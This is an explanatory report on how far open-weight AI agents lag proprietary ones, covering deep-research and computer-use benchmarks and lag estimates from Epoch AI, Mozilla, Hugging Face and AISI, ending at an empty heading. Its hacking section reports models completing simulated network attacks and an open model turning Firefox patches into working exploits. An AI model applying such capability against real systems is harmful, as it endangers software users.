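Alibaba's team ran their tests on 16 September 2025. The table compares their results with the scores they list for OpenAI's deep research. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert-level questions from many subjects, and BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp.

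| Test | OpenAI deep research | Tongyi DeepResearch, average of three runs | Tongyi DeepResearch, Heavy Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 67.4 | 70.9 | not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 26.6 | 32.9 | 38.3 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 42.9 | 46.7 | 58.1 |
| BrowseComp | 51.5 | 43.4 | 58.3 |

OpenAI had launched its product 226 days earlier, so the lag on the first three tests was at most about seven and a half months. In the same comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model without this special training, also beat OpenAI's product on Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp-ZH.

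The results on BrowseComp are less clear. In ordinary use, Alibaba's model scored eight points below OpenAI's. It overtook OpenAI's only in Heavy Mode, in which several agents research the same question in parallel and another model settles on an answer from their condensed reports. This costs several times as much as one attempt. OpenAI's score of 51.5% also took a great deal of computing, but the company didn't publish how much, so nobody can say which system does better for the same money.

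The developers reported these scores themselves, and Alibaba's team sometimes claimed more than it had shown. The team wrote that its model consistently surpassed systems including o3, but o3 scored higher on both versions of BrowseComp (49.7 and 58.1). Alibaba's lead on GAIA is only 3.5 points, and OpenAI's consensus score there was higher than Alibaba's.

Alibaba's model matched deep research on some tests, but deep research dated from February, and a customer choosing between Alibaba and OpenAI that autumn would have compared Alibaba's model with something better. By August, GPT-5 was about seven points ahead of o3 on BrowseComp-Plus. In October, Alibaba's team tested its model on a newer set of questions, xbench-DeepSearch-2510, and ranked it just below ChatGPT-5-Pro.

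### Reports and their citations

People use deep research mainly to get a report with sources. Unlike the tests above, DeepResearch Bench evaluates such reports. It has 100 doctoral-level research tasks, and a language model grades the reports for coverage, depth, readability and how well they follow instructions. A separate measure checks whether the citations support the claims.

*O-Researcher* (Yao et al., 2026) uses this benchmark to compare the phone maker OPPO's own open model with others. Alibaba's model scored 45.66 for report quality, close to the 46.98 of OpenAI's deep research, but it gave no reference links, so its citations could not be scored. Alibaba had rewarded it only for correct final answers during reinforcement learning, which may be why it didn't learn to show its sources. Anyone who wanted a free substitute for OpenAI's cited reports would have noticed the missing links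 immediately, but the short-answer scores didn't reflect them.

Yao and colleagues trained their model for reports from the start. They had several agents split each question into parts, research the parts separately and combine the results. After filtering, they had about 3,500 worked examples, which they used to train Qwen-2.5-72B, an older Alibaba model. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward in three parts:

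reward = 0.6 × report quality + 0.2 × tool use + 0.2 × format

The finished model scored 48.48, about a point and a half above OpenAI's deep research. Yao and colleagues dated their paper 8 January 2026, so by this measure open systems took about eleven months to match deep research in report quality. However, the comparison favours their model, because the quality part of its training reward came from a language model that graded reports on the same four criteria as the benchmark. OpenAI may not have trained deep research for that kind of grading.

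On this benchmark, only 31.99% of its citations supported the claims they were attached to, against 77.96% for OpenAI's product. The Qwen model had scored 44.27% before the training, so the training made the reports look better but their citations less reliable. On a second benchmark, DeepResearchGym, OPPO's model did better than OpenAI's, with citation precision of 51.45 against 33.46. Because these results conflict, it is hard to say whether open models had matched OpenAI's citations by then.

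University researchers with less at stake in the outcome later tested report writing. In *DR³-Eval*, Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 100 research tasks around files collected from volunteers, including documents, pictures and videos. Each task had its own fixed set of web pages, some useful and some misleading. All the models ran in the same harness. With the largest sets of pages, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 65.6 and the open GLM-4.7 averaged 64.1, well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57.0 and GPT-4.1 at 50.9.

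The difference between the top two was small but statistically significant. GLM-4.7 nearly matched the best closed model in the test, Claude Sonnet 4, but that model was old. Chen and colleagues had used it in August 2025, eight months before this comparison came out. Most of the models that Xie and colleagues examined failed most often by making things up rather than by missing the right page, so better search alone would not fix their reports.

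### The remaining gap in 2026

In the March survey *Deep Research of Deep Research*, Yu (2026) judged that open-weight agents were behind closed ones but that the disparity was "not significant". The judgement accompanies a table of star ratings for each agent's research ability and does not refer to a statistical test. Among the open agents, Alibaba's Qwen got the same rating as Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, while DeepSeek and GLM were level with Grok and several other closed systems. Ratings this coarse can show that the two groups overlap, but they could easily hide a difference of ten or twenty points on a test.

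Later measurements found differences of that size. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two open models in three open harnesses. The researchers work for the chip company Qualcomm and were promoting their own harness, so they had an interest in how the harnesses compared but no obvious interest in which model won. These are the results in their harness, where each model did best.

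| Document collection | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 100,000 web pages | 830 | 94.94% | 87.11% | 80.12% |
| Wikipedia, 6 million articles | 232 | 51.29% | 34.05% | 28.45% |
| ClimbMix, 553 million web documents | 57 | 68.42% | 35.09% | 45.61% |

The better open model was about 8 points behind GPT-5.4 on the small collection, 17 on Wikipedia and 23 on the largest. The 23-point figure is rough because it comes from a difference of only 13 questions. But the small collection probably makes the open models look better than they are, because GPT-5.4 scored close to perfect there and had little room to pull ahead, and because the live web is far larger than any of these collections.

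Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model, beat Alibaba's specialist on two of the three collections. It also searched less, making about 14 searches per question on Wikipedia, compared with 35 for the specialist and 42 for GPT-5.4. In 2025 the weakest open models had barely searched. Alibaba's training had fixed this by the autumn, but a model that searches persistently can still choose poor queries or miss evidence in the results.

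The same experiment shows how much a harness can add to a trained model. Alibaba's team had kept its harness simple, arguing that elaborate software goes out of date as models improve. On BrowseComp-Plus, the team's model scored 65.66% in that harness and 80.12% in Qualcomm's, with no further training. Qualcomm's harness searches long passages but shows the model only the most relevant snippet from each, and it leaves out snippets it has already shown. This saves room in the model's context window for a long investigation. The model can still ask for more of the surrounding text.

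Qualcomm's harness also raised GPT-5.4's score, from 84.70% to 94.94%. An open harness helps whichever model runs in it, so better harnesses alone don't bring open models level with closed ones. They can make an open model good enough for a particular job, but they also make scores from different years hard to compare. For example, Alibaba's model got 80% here, while GPT-5 got 70% on the same questions in 2025 with a different search program and a plainer harness.

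No open model reached GPT-5.4's score on any of the three collections. OpenAI also had a newer model by then, GPT-5.5, which Vuong and colleagues used to mark the answers.

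## How long did open systems take to match proprietary computer use?

On a shared test of desktop tasks, an open model passed the model behind OpenAI's Operator after about six and a half months, and another matched Claude Sonnet 4 after about four and a half. Each time, a better proprietary model was already available. By late 2026, open and proprietary models scored within a few points of each other on short tasks, but proprietary models still finished more long tasks.

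### Why computer use was harder to copy

Hugging Face's copy of deep research could work with a text-only browser. An agent that operates a whole computer usually gets a screenshot, and to click a button it has to output the button's position in pixels, a skill researchers call grounding.

Mistakes also do more damage in computer use than in search. A search agent that opens the wrong page can go back, but a wrong click may close a file or change a setting, and the agent then has to continue from there. Wang, Wang and colleagues found in *OpenCUA* (2025) that forgetting to click "Save", or making one stray click, could make an otherwise correct solution fail. They ran one of their smaller models 16 times on the same tasks, with randomness switched off and nearly identical starting screens. It completed 20.1% of the tasks on a single attempt, but 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts. Even a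 different date on the computer could change the result.

A model can find the right button and still fail the task. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general open model, located items on the screen about as well as two small models that Wang and colleagues had trained to use computers. But it completed less than 4% of the desktop tasks, while the two trained models completed about 20% and 23%. The team attributed the difference to planning and noticing errors.

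To learn all this, a model needs examples that show the screen, the action and the reason for it at every step. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye et al., 2025) reports that hardly anyone had recorded such examples. Alibaba could generate search questions from web pages, but an example of computer use also needs working software to carry out the task in.

### From Anthropic's computer use to Operator

The original OSWorld, from 2024, had 369 tasks. The best model of the time completed 12.24% of them, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026).

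In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that let Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a desktop. The model completed 14.9% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark within 15 steps and 22.0% within 50. A step is one turn of looking at the screen and acting.

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 for Pro subscribers in the United States. Its model, Computer-Using Agent (CUA), combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. On each turn it received a screenshot, reasoned about it and earlier screenshots, and then clicked, scrolled or typed. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that CUA completed 38.1% of the OSWorld tasks, compared with 72.4% for humans.

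OpenAI's Operator, the product that copiers had to match, was unreliable. OpenAI tried a few requests ten times each. Operator succeeded every time at putting a shopping list into Todoist, a to-do list app, but only three times at finding a suitable house in Seattle. It found a London venue for 150 people eight times when the request explained which filters to check, and three times when it didn't. It succeeded four times at formatting text in an unfamiliar web editor.

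### UI-TARS, two days before Operator

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, published its open model UI-TARS with researchers at Tsinghua University on 21 January 2025. OpenAI launched Operator two days later, so UI-TARS can't be a copy of it. If the developers were trying to match a proprietary system, it was probably Anthropic's computer use feature, which Qin and colleagues compared with UI-TARS. The larger version, UI-TARS-72B, completed 22.7% of the OSWorld tasks within 15 steps and 24.6% within 50.

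By that comparison, an open model passed Anthropic's computer use in about three months. But ByteDance reported the result itself, and the lead at 50 steps is only about ten tasks. The lead also had little time to matter, because OpenAI's score of 38.1% followed that week.

ByteDance's team started from Alibaba's open Qwen-2-VL and trained it further on about 50 billion tokens. The model learned to describe screenshots, locate items on them and identify what had changed from one to the next. Six million tutorials on using software gave it background knowledge. The team also added written thoughts to the recorded actions so the model would reason before it clicked.

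Recordings were scarce, so the team had the model make its own by attempting tasks on hundreds of virtual machines (simulated computers). The team filtered the attempts using fixed rules, a model's ratings and human reviewers, trained the model on the good ones and repeated the cycle. To teach the model to recover from mistakes, annotators found the step where an attempt went wrong, wrote down the right action and showed how to continue after the mistake. The team then trained the model on pairs of responses to make the corrected one more likely than the faulty one.

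### How the OpenCUA team built its models

The University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, which also runs OSWorld, led the OpenCUA project with partners including Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. The team objected that companies kept the details of their best computer-use agents secret, and set out to publish a complete method. It released the first models in August 2025.

The team began with a recording program that runs in the background on a person's own computer. It captures a video of the screen, every mouse and keyboard signal, and the accessibility tree (a structured list of the windows and buttons on display). The person then reviews the recording and writes a description of the task.

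Annotators from crowdsourcing sites and data companies then recorded themselves doing tasks on their computers. The team asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. The collection, AgentNet, has 22,625 tasks, about 12,000 from Windows and 5,000 each from macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites. One task was to calculate the average and standard deviation of exam scores in a Google Sheet.

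A single recording could contain thousands of mouse movements and key presses. Software merged these into a few actions, such as a click or a typed sentence, and paired each with an image of the screen just before it. For clicks, it used an image from before the mouse started moving, because one from just before the click would have shown the pointer already on the correct button, and the model could have learned to follow the pointer.

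A model that learned directly from these pairs completed only 4.4% of the OSWorld tasks. The recordings showed what people had done but not why, so the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning. It compared the screens before and after each step to judge whether the step was correct. If so, it wrote out the reasoning behind the step, including what had happened so far and the plan. The team left wrong steps out of the training, but the text for a later step could point out the mistake and explain the correction. Earlier projects had asked annotators for flawless demonstrations, from which a model couldn't learn to notice and correct mistakes.

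The team built OpenCUA-32B on Qwen2.5-VL-32B in two stages. The first trained the model to understand screens and locate items on them (grounding), using 35 billion tokens and 224 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The second trained it on the recorded tasks, mixed with more grounding examples and general material to preserve its other abilities. OpenCUA-72B, which followed in October, used 250 billion tokens and 480 chips for the first stage alone. It was also trained on 8,000 attempts by OpenAI's o3 paired with a separate grounding model.

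So these open models got part of their skill from closed ones, through a form of distillation. Outsiders also could not repeat the work exactly. The team trained OpenCUA-32B on 41,428 recordings, but Moonshot AI released only 5,000 of the Ubuntu ones, which it had made.

### The lag in months

The scores for UI-TARS and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this table are from the original OSWorld, with 50 steps. The others are from OSWorld-Verified, with 100 steps for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which did best with 50.

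| Proprietary model | Released | Score | Open model that passed it | Released | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 22.0% | UI-TARS-72B | 21 January 2025 | 24.6% | 3.0 months |
| OpenAI's CUA | 23 January 2025 | 31.4% | OpenCUA-32B | 13 August 2025 | 34.8% | 6.6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 43.9% | OpenCUA-72B | 3 October 2025 | 45.0% | 4.4 months |

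CUA's 31.4% is well below the 38.1% that OpenAI had announced. The two tests differ, and OpenAI found that CUA did better when it could take more steps, so a different step limit may explain part of the gap. If open models had to match 38.1% instead, OpenCUA-72B would be the first to do so, and the lag would be 8.3 months.

OpenCUA-72B effectively tied with Claude Sonnet 4 on OSWorld. It led by 1.1 points, but its own score varied by about that much over three runs. XLANG Lab also tested its own model on a benchmark it had created. It kept OSWorld's tasks out of the training recordings, but its researchers still knew better than other developers what scores well on the benchmark.

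Both times, a newer proprietary model already scored higher. When OpenCUA-32B passed CUA in August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.5% at the same limit of 100 steps, almost seven points more than OpenCUA-32B. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 61.4%, on 29 September, four days before OpenCUA-72B appeared. Open developers were matching old scores sooner, but they were further behind the best proprietary model. Wang and colleagues wrote that the gap was closing, but by their own figures it had grown to 16 points.

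### Open harnesses that call any model

These lags apply to trained models. Open harnesses such as Browser Use, for browsers, and Agent S, for desktops, work with any model, so their programmers don't have to wait for open models to improve. Browser Use supplied part of OpenManus. Going by the references in *OSExpert* (2026), Agent S dates from 2024 and its successor, Agent S2, from 2025, so the first version was also not a copy of Operator.

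The Agent S2.5 harness came out on 1 August 2025, about two weeks before the first OpenCUA models. With OpenAI's o3, it scored 56.0% on OSWorld-Verified, far above Claude Sonnet 4 and CUA, the model behind Operator. So a little over six months after Operator's launch, anyone willing to pay OpenAI for o3 could use free software that beat CUA, but nothing that ran entirely on a user's own machines was as good.

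Qin and colleagues thought trained models would eventually outperform harnesses. Programmers have to write a harness's workflow by hand, and it tends to break on unfamiliar tasks, whereas a trained model can learn from new examples. Models did improve enormously in the following year. Harnesses remained useful, but the better ones now leave more decisions to the model.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began to recommend that models operate a computer by writing short programs, rather than mainly through separate clicks and key presses. In October, a team at Alibaba published an open harness that works this way. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes programs like those in Hugging Face's copy of deep research, but with mouse clicks and typed commands as well. In one run, Astra wrote a program that compared an email draft with a saved version and clicked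 "Send" only if the two matched. The model also decides when it needs a new screenshot, whereas older harnesses sent one after every step.

Zhou and colleagues tested eight models on 82 of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, first with mouse and keyboard alone and then with their full harness. Average partial credit rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, and weaker models gained most. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, rose from 28.0% to 57.7% and Astra from 67.1% to 75.7%, narrowing the gap between them from 39 points to 18. The harness evened out the models more than Qualcomm's did in web research. But the comparison changed several things at once, including access to typed commands, so models that are good at programming may just have stopped losing marks for clumsy clicking.

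Here too, the software came out well before a model did. Alibaba's team published its harness about a month after Astra's release and left a trained model for later.

### More examples without more annotators

By 2026, open developers had found ways around the shortage of recordings. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected software tutorials from YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. A program cut the videos into tasks and worked out the clicks from the narration and on-screen changes. It then broke the tasks into small operations and recombined these into new tasks, each with an automatic check of the result.

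Agents attempted the new tasks on virtual machines. If an attempt failed, the system found the step that went wrong, restored the machine to a saved state from before that step and told the agent what had happened. On tasks that combined 40 operations in three applications, this raised the success rate from 14.6% to 49.8%, and each success became another training example. After about 115,000 tasks and a final round of reinforcement learning, the team's 27-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% on OSWorld-Verified, up from 54.6% for the Qwen model it started from.

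The Shanghai company behind NorthCUA, a family of three open models, uses similar checkpoints. According to *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), the models learned from more than four million steps of computer use. AgentNet has about 420,000 steps, at an average of 18.6 per task.

This method still depends on access to a better model than the one being trained. Yu and colleagues used a better model to label the videos and write the tasks, and the stronger it was, the more their own model improved. Their model improved much less when it did the labeling and writing itself.

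### Short tasks in late 2026

Yu and colleagues ran open and closed models on OSWorld-Verified under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5 came first with 86.3%. Moonshot's open Kimi K3 scored 84.2%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. The difference between Claude and Kimi is about eight tasks. NorthCUA's developers report 88.6% for their largest model, which would put an open model first, but they ran that test themselves.

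All of these scores are well above the human score of about 72%, so the test no longer clearly separates the best models. The scores also aren't comparable with those from 2025, since OpenCUA-72B scored 59.3% in this comparison, 14 points more than its developers had measured.

People can't always run an open-weight model at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Yu and colleagues needed 48 of Nvidia's H200 chips to run it. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B needed no more than eight and scored 81.2%.

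Other tests suggest that OSWorld-Verified makes open models look more capable than they are. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) grades an agent's process as well as its final result. MiniMax M3, an open model, scored 75.2% on OSWorld but 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, where the best open model reached 55.1%. Alibaba's Qwen-CUA scored 84.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which runs on Ubuntu, but 42.0% on MacOSWorld, a separate test on macOS. Closed models are also weaker on macOS. *OS-Omni* (2026) found that three of them beat people on Linux, but the best was almost 26 points behind people on macOS.

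### Long tasks in late 2026

OSWorld 2.0 is harder. In one task, the agent files an expenses claim. It has to follow a guide, find receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, react to an email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

An agent can do most of this and still not file a correct claim, so XLANG Lab gives two scores. Full completion counts only the tasks the agent gets entirely right. Partial credit is the share of checkpoints it passes, with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The two scores can differ widely. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would earn 95% partial credit on average but complete only about a quarter of its tasks (0.95 to the power of 27).

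| Who ran the test | Closed model | Full | Partial | Open model | Full | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLANG Lab, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | not given | 64.2% | Kimi K3 | not given | 55.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 82 tasks only | GPT-6 Astra | 46.3% | 75.7% | Qwen3.8-Max | 28.9% | 64.0% |

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 completed more than four times as many tasks as the best open models. Part of its lead came from a setting that let it take several actions at once. Limited to one action at a time, like the open models, it completed 18.5% of tasks. With the multiple-action setting, it cost about $76 a task, compared with $2.40 for MiniMax M3.

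The gap between open and proprietary systems narrowed within months. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, Kimi K3 was only about eight points behind Claude Opus 5 in partial credit. The models still differed more in how many tasks they fully completed. In Alibaba's harness, Qwen3.8-Max earned 85% as much partial credit as Astra but completed only 62% as many tasks. Full completion matters more to a user who needs a whole task done correctly, such as filing a claim.

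The best results on the full set of 108 tasks come from developers who each used their own harness. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) reports 35.2% full completion for Claude Opus 5 and 32.4% for Astra, with about 72% partial credit for both. NorthCUA's developers report 30.6% full completion and 66.8% partial credit for their largest model. If both sets of figures are accurate, this open model is about five points behind Claude Opus 5 on each measure, but nobody has run the three models under the same conditions.

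Zhou and colleagues also tried four tasks on a real Mac. With the same harness, Qwen3.8-Max produced 19.4 times as much reasoning text as Astra and completed fewer of the tasks. Four tasks are too few to rank the models, but that much more reasoning text would mean longer waits and higher running costs for users of the open model.

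## How far behind are open models on agent tasks in late 2026?

Published estimates put the best open-weight models two to five months behind the best released proprietary ones on broad mixes of tests, and four to seven months behind on hacking. Few of these mixes contain only agent tasks, so no single figure covers agents in general. The lags for deep research and computer use come from comparisons with one product at a time, whereas most of these estimates track the best open model from month to month.

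### How researchers count the months

An open model's lag is usually measured as the number of days between its release and the day a proprietary model first reached the same score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this with the Progress Index, a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

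The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December nobody had, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368 by then. The three-month lag is the age of the score that Moonshot had matched, and it doesn't show how long Moonshot will need to reach 368. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) draws the same distinction using another Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best proprietary model had already reached 60.

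The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that open models were an average of four months behind the leading model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the average covers every day, it includes the waits between releases.

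The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. An open model counted as having caught up with an older model if it beat that model in at least 5% of the samples. If it needed a higher actual score than the older model, the average lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 at 150.0 but below Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, which Google had released five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 could still count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the lenient rule, because the likely range for its score runs from 148 to 159.

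Epoch AI also measured the gap in points, which needs no such rule, and found an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. One pair of models is only a rough guide to the pace of progress, but this pair fits the six-month figure better than the four-month figure.

Mozilla's estimate relates most directly to agents. METR, a research nonprofit, rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results for open and closed models and found that open models lag by about 4.4 months. It describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, so the decimal place is not very reliable.

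Leading open models reached similar scores two to five months after closed ones, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). This Chinese news article covers the findings of Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 30 November. The range comes from AI World, a leaderboard that combines several tests.

Mozilla and Hugging Face both want open models to do well. Hugging Face's business is built around hosting them, and Mozilla campaigns for them. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, called its report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. When it announced the first edition, Mozilla wrote that open models were "no longer playing catch-up", which is hard to reconcile with the 4.4-month lag it measured two months later. That figure is close to Epoch AI's, so the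 advocacy seems to have affected Mozilla's wording more than its measurement.

### What a lag means in task length

Because METR measures task length, a lag in months can be turned into a difference in ability. Suppose the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every D months, and the best open model now equals the closed models of L months ago. Closed models have doubled L/D times since then, so:

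closed task length ÷ open task length = 2^(L/D)

Mozilla found that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 doublings, so closed models would handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would manage tasks of about 6.9 hours at the same success rate. At the same pace, a lag of seven months would mean a ratio of about 2.4.

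Open models were improving faster on Mozilla's fit, with task length doubling every 3.9 months. Putting 3.9 into the formula gives a ratio of about 2.2, but that is how much the open models' own task length grows in 4.4 months. Today's gap should be calculated from the closed rate, because the lag looks back in time. The open rate can be used to estimate how long open models would take to reach the closed models' present level. They would need to grow by a factor of 1.74, which is 0.8 of a doubling and would take about 3.1 months. If both of Mozilla's trends held, the closed models would have moved on by then.

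A model fails half the time on tasks at its limit and fairly often on tasks somewhat below it, so Mozilla oversimplifies when it concludes that both open and closed models can do tasks under eight hours and that neither can do tasks over twelve. The closed model should also do better than the open one on many of the shorter tasks, where both succeed more often than not.

### Tests in which every model has the same harness

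Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks done through typed commands, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mozilla notes that the companies themselves ran most of the tests in that comparison, so the half-point gap means little. If each company tests its model in its own harness, the scores reflect the harness as well as the model. A good harness can raise a model's score by ten points or more, as Qualcomm's did with GPT-5.4 on web research.

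The Hugging Face report includes a fairer test, DeepSWE, in which every model compared worked on software engineering problems in the same harness. 凤凰网 reports these results.

| Model | Availability | Problems solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in the test | not given | 74% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 70% | $13.41 |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 69% | not given |
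| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | 69% | $3.99 |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. On this test, Kimi K3 scored only a point below a model about a month or two older. On the Progress Index, Raschka put Kimi K3 95 days behind at release. For the price of one attempt by Claude Fable 5, a user could run GLM-5.3 three times, and in programming an automatic test can often identify the attempt that worked.

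The testing firm vals.ai also ran Terminal-Bench 2.1, using the same harness for every model. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored within a point of each other, while Opus 4.8 led by about four points. The open model cost less than a fifth as much per test.

A shared harness shows more clearly what the models contribute, but it isn't what most customers use. A company that sells both a model and an agent can train the model to work in its own harness, and a shared harness takes that advantage away. The gap between finished products could therefore be larger than these tests suggest.

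The gap is much wider on scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open models tested scored below 10%. Flash is the smaller of DeepSeek's two main lines, so its size may explain part of the 50-point gap. Even so, open agents that nearly match closed ones at ordinary programming can be far behind when a task also requires scientific knowledge.

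### Hacking tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the most detailed results on cyber tasks, one kind of agent work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* evaluates two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually require an expert with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

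The second is a set of cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

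AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag combines its two results for GLM-5.2. It treats the seven-month result, from cyber ranges, as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. A model may stall on a range because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going, and AISI can't tell which. If planning is the problem, open models would probably trail by more on other long tasks too, but AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

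Later tests are consistent with a lag of this size or slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models and could not solve the hardest levels of a test on flaws in the Chrome browser.

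GLM-5.2 has been through enough of these tests to show how much the lag depends on the task.

| Test | Closed model with a similar score | How much older it was than GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, same harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

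The two-month figure is a minimum, since another closed model may have reached that score before Claude Opus 4.7 did. The lag is longest on the longest task, hacking, but four results for one model are too few to show that lag grows with task length, and hacking differs from the other tests in other ways too.

### What the averages hide

Averages combine skills in which open models nearly match closed ones with skills in which they trail. According to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026), Mozilla's first edition found open models at or near parity in coding, following instructions and general knowledge. Closed models kept an advantage in reasoning, agent tasks and finding information in very long texts.

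Open models can be far behind on long texts. In one test that requires finding several facts scattered through a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. An agent's record of its own work gets longer with every step, so a model that loses track of earlier details is at a growing disadvantage as a task goes on. Mozilla also gives Claude Fable 5 a 92-point Elo lead over Kimi K3 in professional knowledge work. Under the usual formula, that means reviewers would prefer Claude's work in about 63% of direct comparisons.

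The published lags may also be too short, for two reasons that Epoch AI gives. First, open models tend to do worse, relative to closed ones, on private tests whose questions developers have never seen, plausibly because developers of open models work harder at raising scores on public tests. Second, Epoch AI can only rate models that have enough public results, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models. Raschka makes this second point about his own figures. If a company keeps a model to itself for two months before launch, a lag counted from the launch is two months shorter than one counted from when the company first had the model.

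Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Testers also often use open models through hosting companies, which can lower a model's scores by compressing it to save money.

Most of these figures assume that the user can run the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, which needs dozens of specialised chips, or pay someone who does. Smaller models are further behind. According to Mozilla's report, as cited by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models of up to a year earlier. So someone who wants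 to run an agent on their own desktop computer should expect a lag closer to a year than to four months.

An open model that lags behind closed ones may still be capable enough for a particular purpose. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, which Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop. At the time, GLM-5.3 trailed the closed models by six or seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index.

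### Is the lag shrinking?

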